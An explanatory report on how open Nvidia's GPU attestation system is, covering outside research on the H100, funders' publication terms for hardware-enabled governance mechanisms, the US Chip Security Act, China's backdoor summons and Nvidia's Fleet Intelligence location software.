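Anyone can read the source code of Nvidia's verifier and confirm that it compares the hashes correctly. The code doesn't show what the hashes represent, because the verifier doesn't need that information to compare them. For index 9, for example, it just looks up the expected value and checks whether the GPU reported the same one. In the sample file Nvidia published for a Blackwell GPU, the entries have names like "Measurement_0" and "Measurement_1".

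Nobody can work backwards from a hash to a firmware file. Someone who already had the file could try to reproduce the hash, but would need to know which bytes the GPU measures and in what order. A match would identify the file but not show what its machine code does. To learn what the code does from a hash, an auditor would need a description of each measurement, a way to reproduce it and the source code behind it. For the GPU's firmware, Nvidia's public documents provide only the broad categories of measurement.

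One developer wrote on Nvidia's forum that the generic names gave no insight into what the GPU had measured, and asked for documentation matching each number to a piece of firmware or a setting. In March 2026 lripoll96, a user of Nvidia's verifier, reported in *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot* that H100s on Google's cloud passed attestation after a full stop and start but failed after a reboot. The signatures, certificates and version numbers were all correct, and only index 9 differed. The verifier printed the expected and actual hashes and labelled the source "Firmware". The same two hashes appeared in failures eleven days apart, which made random corruption unlikely. The user asked what index 9 stood for and whether any documentation explained the numbers. It is unclear whether either developer got an answer, and Nvidia does not seem to have published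 a list of what each number refers to on its GPUs.

Without a list, it is hard to tell tampering from a harmless change. Nvidia's repair process for some Hopper GPUs permanently turns off a faulty memory channel by changing fuses in the chip. The repaired GPU works normally, but older drivers do not recognise its new measurements, so attestation fails. Nvidia says these failures are not a security problem. An inspector who got the same result from a foreign data centre would have to ask Nvidia whether someone had attacked the chip or repaired it. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* similarly advises users to fetch a report again if its signature fails, and to contact Nvidia if the problem continues.

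A related question on the developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, did get a useful answer. The developer who asked it reported that attestation still passed with a modified Nvidia driver loaded. The reply explained that the GPU measures its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads onto it, but not the driver itself. The name "driver measurements" had misled the developer.

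CENSUS came to the same conclusion and pointed out that a malicious driver could interfere with the exchange of encryption keys. Users have to check the driver separately, through the main processor's attestation and the operating system. This makes the system awkward to audit, because GPU attestation covers firmware whose source code is closed but not the driver, whose source code outsiders can read.

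Nvidia gives much more information about its network cards. Nvidia's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* has a table that explains each index. Some of its entries are:

| Index | What the network card measures |
|---|---|
| 1 | Version number of the measurement format |
| 6 | Hash of Nvidia's firmware settings for the network card |
| 11 | Hash of the network card's firmware |
| 12 | Hash of the hardware configuration |
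| 14 | Whether anyone has used special debugging permissions since the last reset |

Nvidia's *ConnectX-9 Measurements* provides a similar table for a newer card. These tables do not reveal the firmware's code, which users still see only as a hash. But a user whose network card failed at index 12 would know to check the hardware configuration. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* lists network and switch chips but no GPUs. Nvidia evidently does not think such labels are too dangerous to publish in general, though it could have a reason specific to GPUs for withholding them.

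### Open tools around closed firmware

Nvidia published its first attestation tools as part of nvTrust, a collection of software for confidential computing. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, dates the repository to July 2023 and lists an Apache 2.0 licence. The Attestation SDK, a newer set of tools written mainly in C++, has replaced nvTrust's Python programs for checking GPUs. Nvidia says the SDK has the same licence except where otherwise noted, and can attest supported GPUs even when confidential computing is off. That could help a regulator check a chip's identity and firmware without asking its owner to set up a confidential virtual machine.

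| Part of the system | What is public | What outsiders can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| nvTrust and the Attestation SDK | Source code | Check, change or replace the verifier |
| Kernel-mode drivers | Source code | See how the computer communicates with the GPU |
| Reference measurements | Signed hashes with numbered names | Compare them with a GPU's report |
| GPU firmware | Machine code | Check who signed it, or try to reverse-engineer it |
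| Security processors | General descriptions in talks, patents and forum posts | Infer roughly what each one does |
| Control registers | A small number named in open code | Read the ones that remain accessible |
| CUDA user-mode driver | Machine code | Watch its exchanges with other software |

CUDA is Nvidia's platform for running general computations on a GPU, and most AI software for Nvidia chips depends on it. The kernel-mode drivers in the table run inside the operating system and manage the hardware and its memory. The user-mode driver runs alongside the application and prepares the computations.

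On the five-level scale of disclosure, the verifier and the kernel-mode drivers are at the source level. The security processors are at the architecture level, though the public descriptions of them are incomplete. Someone could use the open code to build a new verifier for Nvidia's GPUs, but not to build a compatible GPU. They also couldn't use it to add a licence check to an existing GPU, because the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. FlexHEG's designers hoped to avoid much of this difficulty by treating the AI chip as a black box.

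### How outside researchers pieced the H100 together

The most thorough public account of the closed parts is a study by Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University, whose description of the start-up process appears above. They released it in 2025 and presented it at MLSys, a machine learning systems conference, in 2026. They investigated how the H100's protections worked because Nvidia's guides explain how to switch them on but leave many technical details undefined. For example, the FSP, the GSP and SEC2 appeared in diagrams with little explanation of what each did.

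The researchers started with an article by Nvidia engineers, a conference talk, Nvidia's technical guides and several patents. The patents had more detail than the guides, but lawyers had written them broadly enough to cover many designs. To find out which design Nvidia had built, the researchers ran an H100 in a confidential virtual machine and recorded what the software sent to each processor. They added monitoring code to the open kernel-mode drivers. They could not do that with CUDA's closed driver, so they replaced OpenSSL, an open-source encryption library that CUDA uses, with a version that recorded every call. They compared these recordings with the patents.

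This worked well for the connections between the computer and the GPU. The researchers identified all 44 encryption keys that the two sides derive from one shared secret: 6 for the GSP, 6 for SEC2 and 32 for the eight engines that copy data. CENSUS also counted 44 keys in use, out of 112 slots in the driver's key store. The agreement is reassuring, but both groups studied the same driver, so it does not confirm what the firmware does with the keys.

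The researchers also tested how much of the GPU the host computer could still read in confidential mode. A GPU's control registers are small storage locations that hold its settings and status, and the host normally reads them through a 16-megabyte window. Nvidia had explained that confidential mode hides most of these registers from the host. The researchers wrote a program that read the entire window four bytes at a time, about 4.2 million reads, and ran it with the mode off and on.

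| Result of each read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

With the mode on, 1,042 fields still returned a value. Nvidia has said that some registers stay accessible because operators need them to manage the GPU, so the number alone isn't evidence of a flaw. But there is no public documentation of what each register does, and only a few appear in the open code. The researchers asked Nvidia to explain what the exposed fields do and why they must stay readable. A reading of zero could mean either that the register is hidden or that nothing exists at that address.

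The researchers examined six paths by which data moves between the virtual machine and the GPU. They could assess five: commands to the GSP, the GSP's memory transfers, error reports, shared memory management and the erasing of old data. They could not assess the sixth, which CUDA uses for its own operations. Their modified encryption library showed which keys CUDA requested, but they could not see how CUDA used them because its code is closed. For this path, they could only describe how a secure design ought to work, and they labelled that part of the paper as speculation.

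The CUDA path carries the customer's data, the model's weights and the code that runs on the GPU, so it is probably the path customers care about most. It would also matter to a regulator who wants proof of what a developer ran, because the regulator has to know how that code reaches the chip. The gap means that outsiders have to take the path's security on trust, though it does not show that the path is insecure.

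The researchers followed the usual practice of reporting all their security findings to Nvidia's product security team before publishing them. This practice limits the openness of outside research. In the slides for their 2026 talk, Gu and colleagues called Nvidia's system a major step forward but concluded that "the proprietary components still challenge security analysis".

Their experiments covered one GPU at a time, on particular driver and firmware versions. Any update can change the closed parts, and researchers would have to repeat much of the work to find out how. Nvidia could more easily keep documentation current, although outsiders would still want experiments to confirm it.

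### Blackwell and Rubin

Nvidia's later chips have somewhat better documentation, but the main gaps remain. Nvidia publishes reference measurements for Blackwell in the same format as for Hopper, with the same uninformative names. The Linux documentation covers the start-up process for both generations. Gu and colleagues also noticed code in the open driver that seems to let SEC2 start the GSP on Blackwell, a job that belongs to the FSP on Hopper. They took this as a sign that Nvidia was moving security functions between processors, but they had to infer it from the code.

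Some of Nvidia's documents are out of date. One item in an attestation result shows whether the GPU belongs to a supported generation. Nvidia still describes the accepted generations as Ampere or Hopper, but a sample result that Intel published in June 2026 shows two Blackwell GPUs passing that check. The error is small, but an inspector who relied on Nvidia's description would expect a Blackwell chip to fail.

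Outside research on Blackwell has focused on speed. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compares the same workloads with confidential computing on and off, on a server with eight B200 chips. With the right settings, confidential computing slowed running finished models by about 1% to 3%, and it slowed training on all eight chips by 10% to 13%. Most of the training slowdown came from encrypting NVLink traffic between the chips. Petrie and Aarne had found no public details of that encryption in 2025, so the measurements fill one of the gaps they identified.

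Asad and Grunseid measured the protection's overhead, but they state that they did not audit any security property and took Nvidia's guarantee as given. They also found that confidential mode disables Nvidia's detailed timing and profiling tools because those could leak information about the protected workload. This is sensible for privacy, but it makes the chip harder for outsiders to study and could hinder governance schemes meant to use the same tools to count a chip's operations. No study of Blackwell comparable to the IBM and Ohio State work on the H100 seems to be public.

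Nvidia's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* explains the numbered measurements of the switch chip that connects GPUs in Rubin, the generation after Blackwell. It follows the same style as the tables for network cards but does not cover the GPU. It is unclear whether Nvidia has published or plans to publish a similar table for Rubin GPUs.

### What Intel and AMD make public

Intel already lets outsiders trace a hash to readable code. On machines that use TDX, a small protected program called the quoting enclave signs a statement of what a protected virtual machine is running. Intel publishes the enclave's source code, with instructions and tools that fix every detail of the build. CENSUS followed the instructions and got a program whose hash matched the one Intel had signed. An auditor can therefore read the source code and know that the signed program was built from it. The flexHEG group wanted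 something similar for its guarantee processor.

Intel was less open about the TDX module, the software that keeps the virtual machines separate. As of April 2025, CENSUS found no official way to rebuild the module and confirm its hash, so it had to treat the hash as a black box. Intel's attestation also depends on secrets that only Intel holds. CENSUS says Intel has a private key it could use to certify attestation keys itself, so users should check the measurements in a report rather than rely only on the service's verdict. Reproducible code reduces how much users must trust the manufacturer, but it does not help if the manufacturer misuses a signing key.

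AMD has published technical papers on SEV, its counterpart to TDX. The study by Gu and colleagues also cites two security reviews by Google researchers, of AMD's security processor in 2022 and Intel's TDX in 2023. It cites no similar review of the security processors in Nvidia's GPUs. A review by a large customer is a form of auditing and can give the public useful evidence even if the manufacturer keeps some of the design private.

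Comparing Nvidia with Intel and AMD is somewhat unfair. Intel and AMD had sold confidential computing products for years before the H100 appeared, and outside researchers had already found many flaws in them. Nvidia's system also has to work with a much larger body of existing GPU software. Still, Intel's quoting enclave shows that a chip company can let outsiders reproduce a security-critical program without publishing its processor designs.

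### Nvidia's stated reason for withholding details

Nvidia has said very little about why it keeps these parts closed. The closest thing to a public explanation is a reply on its developer forum. In *About CE and SEC2*, a developer asked how SEC2 and the GPU's copy engines work together in confidential computing. The respondent said the two names were internal terms for parts of the chip and added, "Unfortunately, we do not document these further." The respondent referred the developer to Nvidia's white paper for everything needed to use the feature, and offered to try to add more if necessary.

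This explanation is based on what customers need and does not mention trade secrets or the risk of helping attackers, although either could be a factor. It makes sense for an ordinary customer, who wants to run a workload safely and doesn't need a description of SEC2, but it is a poor answer for an auditor, who has to find out whether the feature does what the manufacturer promises.

Nvidia's other publications do not suggest a strict policy of security by obscurity. Its patents describe SEC2's functions in more detail than its customer guides, and an engineer told a stranger on a forum the order of the start-up process. The tables for network cards also disclose the type of information missing for GPUs. This may be because different product teams have different habits. The network-card documents follow guidelines from the Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data-centre designs,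 and use a newer file format than the GPU reference measurements.

There is more reason to think Nvidia deliberately withheld the source code for the firmware and the CUDA driver. Both are central to its business, and it has published so much of the surrounding software that it has presumably considered what to keep private. But it does not appear to have explained publicly what it chooses to withhold or why.

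## Reasons given for openness, and funders' publication terms

Nvidia has barely explained why it withholds parts of its attestation system. The people who design and fund hardware-enabled mechanisms have said more about why they want openness. One of the earliest clear statements is in the flexHEG interim report of August 2024, which calls for the device to be fully open source so that every party to an agreement can trust it. By September a funder was giving applicants the same reason. It had not yet paid anyone to build the device, so it was not justifying a release after the fact.

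However, this reason applies only to the finished device. Engineers could develop it in private for years and then show the source code to the other side's inspectors, so justifying public research takes a further argument.

### What a chip's owner has to trust

Dalrymple (2025) began the February talk *flexHEG* with three properties that security engineers want a computer to have. Confidentiality means that nobody else can read your data, integrity means that nobody can alter it, and availability means that nobody can erase it or stop you from running a computation.

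Dalrymple argues that a chip's owner must be able to rely on it for confidentiality and integrity, whatever firmware updates arrive later, but that a government or other authority may restrict availability by blocking certain computations. The block must hold even if the owner attacks the chip with help from a foreign state. In return, the chip may block the owner's work only under policies that the authority has disclosed, and the authority must not have a "secret lever" for shutting the owner down.

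An owner cannot inspect updates that nobody has written yet, so Dalrymple wants the device to be able to work behind a data diode, a connection that physically lets data in but not out. Firmware with a back door could then collect secrets but not send them out. Location checks could still work, because the chip would work out its position from signed satellite broadcasts without replying. New rules could arrive by the same one-way route, perhaps every ten minutes.

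In the talk, Dalrymple argued for openness about the rules but not for publishing the design. Even the rules could include some confidential material, such as data for testing an AI model. A data diode also gives the owner less reason to read the firmware, because the protection does not depend on what the firmware does.

The diode doesn't rule out a secret means of control, though. An ordinary update could contain a hidden shutdown command that the published rules don't mention. To exclude that, someone the owner trusts would have to inspect the firmware and circuits. Dalrymple's requirements therefore call for an auditable device, but the design would have to be public only if the owners and the authorities could not agree on auditors.

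Dalrymple also described HACMS, a project that the US military research agency DARPA ran from 2013 to 2017, as proof that programmers can write software with no exploitable bugs. The method, formal verification, uses mathematical proof to show that a program does what its specification requires. If the guarantee processor ran such software, attackers would gain little from reading it, so there would be less reason to hide it, though Dalrymple did not draw this conclusion. A proof also covers only the properties someone thought to specify. In the talk, Dalrymple was less confident about stopping physical and electromagnetic attacks, which is also the area where secrecy is easiest to justify.

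### The proposal for a public research programme

Ammann and Dalrymple, in *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, made a fuller case for doing the research in public. The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, published the essay after the April 2025 flexHEG reports, which it cites. The argument has five steps:

1. People hesitate to adopt AI because developers cannot prove what they say about their models. Ammann and Dalrymple compare this to the used-car market before the odometer, when buyers could not tell how far a car had been driven.
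2. Software cannot solve the problem alone. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, still cost far too much for AI, and there are many cheap ways to tamper with monitoring that has no basis in hardware.
3. Companies will not develop the hardware soon enough. Much of the benefit would go to the public, and none of the usual companies has the right combination of skills, money and incentives.
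4. Outside money should therefore pay for a three-year programme costing about $30 million. DARPA's programmes are one model. Another is a focused research organisation, usually a non-profit with a single technical goal and a deadline. The programme would demonstrate a prototype, and industry would then build products to open specifications.
5. The work must happen in the open, so that a wider community can understand, test and improve the design, and come to trust it.

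In the last step, Ammann and Dalrymple give security and trust as separate reasons for openness. On security, they cite decades of cybersecurity experience and conclude that "building securely means building openly". Much of that experience comes from software and cryptography. The proposed device also has an anti-tamper enclosure, and they neither make an exception for it nor explain why the same lesson should apply.

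The argument from trust is stronger, because the essay recommends that the United States widely export AI chips containing this hardware, and foreign buyers would want to know that the chips have no back doors. The essay proposes letting independent researchers check the design.

It is less clear how much would stay open once industry took over. A company could follow an open specification and still keep its own source code private. The funder would have to prevent this through grant terms or a certification scheme, and the essay discusses neither.

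### Arguments for withholding part of a design

Nobody in this field seems to have published a full argument for secrecy. The case for it comes from short remarks and from how companies behave.

The clearest remark is about physical protection and comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises grants on behalf of a few large donors. In its call for flexHEG projects, *Application Announcement* (2024), SFF said that open-sourcing the design of parts that reveal tampering might make them less effective. It gave no evidence or further explanation. The remark probably reflects the habit of obscurity in hardware security that Petrie and Aarne described.

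Petrie and Aarne also considered a protection that would work only if the manufacturer kept its firmware secret. The chip could decrypt the firmware only with the enclosure's own key, so breaking into the enclosure would leave the attacker with a useless chip. They noted that an attacker with one copy of the firmware could unlock every device, and that a single employee could leak it. This is Rohlf's problem of a weakness common to every chip, and it is a reason to publish the firmware and protect each chip in some other way.

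Companies have commercial reasons too. In December 2022 the hardware designer who writes the blog bunniestudios said that makers of secure elements, the small chips that protect cryptographic keys in devices such as phones and bank cards, had traditionally relied on closed source and confidentiality agreements. Cramium, a start-up in this business, had asked the designer for advice on being more open.

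A company willing to publish its chip design may not be free to publish all of it. To lay out a chip, engineers need a set of files from the factory that will make it. Google and the company eFabless had made such files public, but only for relatively simple chips with features of 90 to 180 nanometres, far larger than those on an AI chip. Factories usually keep the files for newer processes confidential. A company could therefore publish its circuit description but not the final layout, which inspectors would want to compare with a scan of the chip.

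*Can We Build Trustable Hardware?*, from bunniestudios, suggests that openness achieves less than people hope. The makers of Novena, an open-hardware computer, checked each part for openness and found that no modern computer could start without several pieces of closed firmware. Critics suggested designing a new processor from scratch, but the author eventually thought this short-sighted. An open guarantee processor would have the same problem because closed components would surround it, though the flexHEG group designed its interlock to deal with this.

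The replies to the case for secrecy mostly concern what users can check. Bellemare notes that academics have tried to explain closed designs such as Intel's SGX from the outside, but they cannot know every detail.

Chutes, which offers confidential computing on GPUs, made public the software that sets up and checks its protected machines. In *I Built an Open Source TEE Stack for Confidential GPU Compute*, the company acknowledges that adversaries can study the system in detail. It published the software anyway because asking users to take its word would defeat the purpose of a protected environment.

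This is a useful example but a fairly easy case, because Chutes can repair its software with an update, unlike the maker of an enclosure. Chutes also gave its explanation after the release. The source code was not yet enough for a full check, because the company was still working on reproducible builds like those of Intel's quoting enclave.

### What the funders require

SFF's call, which closed on 6 October 2024, had the most specific rule. By default, recipients had to release all their intellectual property. Documents would carry a CC-BY licence, which lets anyone reuse them with credit, and software the MIT and Apache 2 licences, which allow almost any use, including in commercial products. SFF made an exception for designs that openness might weaken, and gave tamper-evident parts as the example.

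For a finished prototype, the call also suggested handing over a video of the device working, an account of how the team built it, and all the digital files, including software, firmware, circuit diagrams and gateware (the configuration of a programmable chip). A project that did all this would reach the source level of disclosure. The call did not specify who would decide whether an exception applied, or how much a recipient who got one would still have to publish.

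The contact for applicants' questions was someone called Nora at SFF, most likely Nora Ammann, who had co-written the interim report. The funder's rule and the researchers' argument therefore probably came from some of the same people. This makes the rule more likely to have reflected a judgement about AI chips in particular, but it also means the call is not independent support for the argument.

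The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of awards, *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024), shows $4.1 million in recommended grants, funded by Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson. About three quarters was for three companies: $1.34 million for two projects at Earendil, $1.23 million for Amodo Design and $461,000 for TamperSec. About $1 million more was for university groups, the largest of them at the University of Southern California.

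TamperSec makes the kind of product that the exception describes, so its funder may have let it keep the design private. It is unclear whether that happened, because the fund lists the grants as general support and does not say which ones required publication. The fund also warns that some grants might not go ahead. The call had asked for documented prototypes within 12 months, but the lack of a complete public design two years later could simply mean that the work is unfinished.

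Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, set less strict terms. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*, open until 6 June 2025, offered between $2 million and $10 million in total. Longview strongly preferred applicants who would open-source their results, and the one reason it gave was to maximise the results' impact. It asked all applicants to explain how they would share code and hardware designs, but it was also willing to fund companies that planned to sell their technology to chip makers. For location checks, it would accept either open-source software that others could build on or an organisation able to run the checks as a service.

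The British agency ARIA used to leave openness mostly to recipients, but now requires it in some programmes. Under the general rules that ARIA (2024) described in May of that year, recipients own the intellectual property they create. The agency wanted to avoid hindering commercial use, and it limited the share that a university could take when an inventor starts a company. In its *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024), dated 30 October, ARIA says it will treat a project's results as the recipient's confidential information.

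A year later, ARIA's call *Trust Everything, Everywhere* (2025) required the same three licences as SFF and a promise not to use any resulting patents aggressively. It was for studies of up to £20,000 and excluded the development of new hardware.

ARIA's *Scaling Trust Call for proposals*, published on 10 February 2026, is part of a £49.8 million programme on how AI agents can deal with one another securely. All software from the funded projects must carry both the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences. The call invites research on tamper-resistant hardware, and ARIA's *Scaling Trust FAQs* confirm that hardware security is within the programme's scope, although the programme is not about governing AI chips. The licence rule mentions only software, so it is less clear what a team that designed a casing or a sensor would have to release. In exceptional circumstances, recipients can ask not to publish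 some results, and ARIA decides case by case.

| Funder and programme | Date | Rule on open release | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, flexHEG round | Autumn 2024 | Required by default, except where openness might weaken a design | All parties must be able to trust the device |
| Longview Philanthropy, hardware-enabled mechanisms | Closed June 2025 | Strongly preferred | Greater impact |
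| ARIA, general terms | May 2024 | Recipient owns the results | Fewer obstacles to commercial use |
| ARIA, Trust Everything, Everywhere | October 2025 | Required, with a patent promise | Transparency and collaboration |
| ARIA, Scaling Trust | February 2026 | Required for software, with exceptions case by case | Wider adoption |

Only SFF based its rule on the need for rival parties to inspect the device. Longview, and ARIA in its later programmes, mainly wanted other people to use the results. That is also a deliberate reason for openness, but it would apply equally to a new programming tool and involves no judgement about whether publication helps or harms the security of a governed chip.

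None of this shows why the April 2025 flexHEG reports are public. Petrie and colleagues state that ARIA commissioned the reports but give no details of the contract. ARIA may have required publication, or the researchers may have chosen it.

### Reviewing research before publication

In fields such as virology, some funders and institutions review research for information that could help someone cause harm. The flexHEG reports and the calls from SFF, Longview and ARIA do not seem to describe such a review process. Individual research groups may have their own policies, public or internal.

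SFF's exception identifies a type of design that may need protection, and ARIA's rule gives recipients a way to ask for it. Neither includes a way to judge the risk of publishing. A reviewer would need to know, for example, whether publishing the layout of a sensor mesh would save an attacker a week of work or a year, and whether independent experts would find enough flaws to outweigh that risk.

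ARIA's standard grant letter includes some security duties, but a team could meet them all and still publish a detailed guide to defeating an enclosure. Recipients must take account of the agency's guidance on secure innovation and trusted research. Before they transfer or license their results, they must consider the National Security and Investment Act 2021, under which the British government can examine certain deals. They must also consider physical risks to the public if their project could affect people directly.

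Longview wanted to pay people to attack existing chips and new mechanisms. It would consider dedicated teams, closed competitions among experts it had vetted, and open competitions. It was especially interested in hardware flaws that manufacturers cannot repair after a chip leaves the factory. The usual practice of giving the manufacturer time to issue a fix would not help much with these flaws, because chips already in use would stay vulnerable. The call does not include a rule on when, or whether, testers should publish them.

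Another part of ARIA's Scaling Trust, a series of contests between AI agents, has a clearer rule on timing. Competitors can keep their agents private during a season, but they must open-source a winning agent to claim the prize. A funder of chip security could similarly let a team keep a design secret during testing, then pay the final part of the grant when the team publishes it.

### Why much of this work would be public anyway

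Many of these papers would probably be public even if nobody had argued for openness. A think tank has influence only if people read what it writes. The Institute for Progress presents Ammann and Dalrymple's essay as one of a series of projects that "need people to build them" and asks interested readers to get in touch, so the essay had to be public to recruit strangers. The first flexHEG memo also had to be public, because it aimed to make both chip companies and governments more willing to adopt the technology.

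Academics need publications to get jobs and grants, so university groups would normally publish their results whether or not SFF required it. SFF also warned that charities outside the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia might have to make stricter open-source commitments. That condition is unrelated to AI chips and exists because donors are expected, under American charity law and custom, to make sure that grants are spent responsibly.

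Outside researchers also have few secrets to keep. Petrie and Aarne, for example, had not seen Nvidia's proprietary designs, so they could not have leaked them. An Nvidia engineer writing the same report would have needed the company's permission, and the company might have removed the most useful details.

Outsiders cannot put a mechanism into a commercial chip themselves, so they have to persuade someone who can. Longview listed four ways they could make a difference: build something that chip makers might buy, demonstrate that an idea works, answer technical questions for later developers, or write protocols for using the hardware. The last three involve publishing, because they depend on other people being able to read the results.

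The first way gives researchers a reason to keep their work secret or delay publishing it. A start-up that hopes to sell an enclosure to chip makers may not want competitors to copy it. ARIA told applicants not to put patentable ideas in their proposals before filing for a patent, since an inventor who reveals an invention too early can lose the right to protect it. Because companies often have these incentives, if one in SFF's round published a design it could have sold, that would be much better evidence of commitment to openness than another university paper.

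## Chinese, American and Nvidia responses, 2025 to 2026

Governments acted before the designs were finished. In May 2025, members of the US Congress proposed requiring location checks on exported AI chips. Twelve weeks later, a Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over fears that its chips already contained back doors. Nvidia denied this. By the end of 2026, Nvidia had its own software for locating chips and was requiring some foreign customers to use it.

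### The Chip Security Act as introduced

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025, and the House version followed a week later. AGORA, an archive of AI laws and proposals, holds the House version as *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025). The wording is almost the same, except that only the Senate version involves the Secretary of Defense in the assessments. Both versions cover advanced chips in certain export-control categories and computers that contain them. A "chip security mechanism" could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, so a manufacturer might be able to comply without redesigning its chips.

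The bill set the Commerce Department these deadlines:

| Deadline | What the department would have to do |
|---|---|
| 180 days after the bill becomes law | Require a location check on every covered chip before export, and require licensed exporters to report chips that turn up in the wrong place, reach the wrong user or show signs of tampering |
| 1 year after the bill becomes law | Assess what further mechanisms chips should have, and report to Congress |
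| 2 years after that assessment | Require any further mechanisms it has chosen |
| 2 years after the bill becomes law, then every year for 3 years | Assess newly developed mechanisms and suggest where export rules could be relaxed for chips that have the required ones |

The location check would have to use techniques that were "feasible and appropriate" on the day the bill became law, so a company that showed before then that it could locate its chips precisely would make a strict requirement easier to justify. That gives chip makers a reason to withhold early results, though there is no public evidence that any company has acted on it.

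The one-year assessment would cover many of the ideas in the research literature. Officials would study tamper protection, workload verification, and ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. Slowing or disabling a smuggled chip would fit that description, so the bill allowed for a shutdown function without requiring one. Officials would also have to consider whether each mechanism slows the chip or introduces new security flaws, and estimate the cost of defeating the mechanisms at scale. In 2024, Rohlf had asked the same question about attackers' costs.

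Commerce would submit its report to Congress in unclassified form but could add a classified annex. The estimate of attackers' costs is an obvious candidate for the annex, because smugglers could use it to find the cheapest attack. But outside researchers such as Petrie and Aarne badly need it.

The bill also directed Commerce to "prioritize confidentiality" when requiring further mechanisms, but this instruction does not apply to the initial location check. It appears under the heading "Privacy", so it probably concerns information about the chips' users rather than the secrecy of the designs.

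Neither version required manufacturers to publish a mechanism or let independent experts inspect it, so a company could have complied with closed firmware. Exporters would have had to report tampering to a Commerce official, but not to other chip owners or to researchers who might find a fix. The department could also have kept a register of each exported chip's location and user, but the bill did not specify who could see it.

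### China's summons of Nvidia

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. The Chinese service of the German broadcaster DW reported in *网信办约谈后 英伟达：芯片没有“后门”漏洞* that the United States had just lifted an April ban on selling the H20 to China. Reuters had reported that week that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20 chipsets from its manufacturer, TSMC.

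The regulator's statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, based its concern partly on US lawmakers' calls for tracking functions in exported chips, which fits Cotton's bill. It also said American AI experts had revealed that the technology for tracking Nvidia's chips and shutting them down remotely was "already mature". In Asia Times' version, the experts had "confirmed" this, which sounds more authoritative.

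The regulator's statement did not name the experts, any publication, or any organisation that had studied these mechanisms, such as CNAS or RAND. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* had discussed chips that could stop working without a licence, but the statement shows only that the regulator was paying attention to American discussion of the subject, not which reports, if any, its officials had read.

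The published research did not fully support the claim about maturity. Location checks were the closest to ready, but remote shutdown existed publicly only in papers and plans. The unnamed experts may have known about private work or exaggerated. The regulator may also have given their remarks more weight than they intended.

The public evidence showed that some Americans wanted chips to have these functions and thought they were possible, but it did not show that Nvidia had put them in the H20. The suspicion that it had was not absurd, because a government that planned to use a secret shutdown function would not announce it, and outsiders could not read the source code of Nvidia's GPU firmware to check.

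The summons also showed a disadvantage of publishing only the policy case for a mechanism. A Chinese official who read such a report would learn that influential Americans wanted to restrict chips after selling them, but would find no code or design that could show how the restriction would work. The flexHEG group's proposed solution, a device that the other side could inspect, did not yet exist in July 2025.

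### The state-linked article and Nvidia's denial

Nvidia replied at once that its chips had no back doors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, published an article about the H20 on WeChat. According to The Standard's *Chinese state media says Nvidia H20 chips not safe for China*, the article raised security concerns about the chip, called it neither advanced nor environmentally friendly, and concluded that "we certainly have the option not to buy it".

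Two of those three complaints are not about back doors, and the conclusion reads more like advice to buyers than the result of a technical investigation. The article is also weak evidence of what Chinese officials had concluded, because it came from a media account rather than the regulator. The Standard's report does not link the security complaint to any American publication.

Nvidia gave a longer answer that month in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, aimed at Washington as well as Beijing. The company noted that some "pundits and policymakers" wanted hardware that could disable GPUs remotely without the user's knowledge or consent, and that some people suspected such hardware already existed. It replied that "NVIDIA GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors."

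Outsiders have no good way to check the factual claim in the first half of that reply. Nvidia could offer stronger evidence than its word by publishing its firmware's source code with a reproducible build, as Intel does for its quoting enclave, or by showing the code to inspectors whom the Chinese government trusts. Neither step would rule out a back door in the chip's circuits.

The second half is a position on policy, and it is less clear which controls it covers. Nvidia objected to controls that work without the owner's knowledge and consent. That describes what Dalrymple called a "secret lever", but not a usage licence that buyers know about before they buy the chip. Many owners would still reasonably describe the issuer's power to refuse renewal as a kill switch.

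### Fleet Intelligence, from optional to compulsory

The denial did not rule out software that locates chips with the customer's cooperation. On 9 December 2025, Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) reported that Nvidia had built such software and been demonstrating it privately for some months. Unnamed sources said the software could indicate which country a chip was in, used the GPUs' confidential computing features, and would be optional for customers to install.

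Nvidia announced the service publicly the next day. The product, now called Fleet Intelligence, included an open-source agent, a small program that customers could install on the computers that hold their GPUs. Nvidia presented the product mainly as a way to keep large numbers of chips working efficiently. It also told CNBC, in a report carried by Vietnam Star, that the software did not let Nvidia or anyone else disable a chip.

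The service became generally available in May 2026. According to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA’s New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026), it was free and worked with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, whatever scheduling software a data centre used.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* covered a report that, before the end of November 2026, Nvidia was already requiring cloud providers in the region to join a monitoring programme to qualify for official partner status. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reported that Nvidia announced on 30 November that it would require all "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, so the requirement does not apply to every cloud provider abroad.

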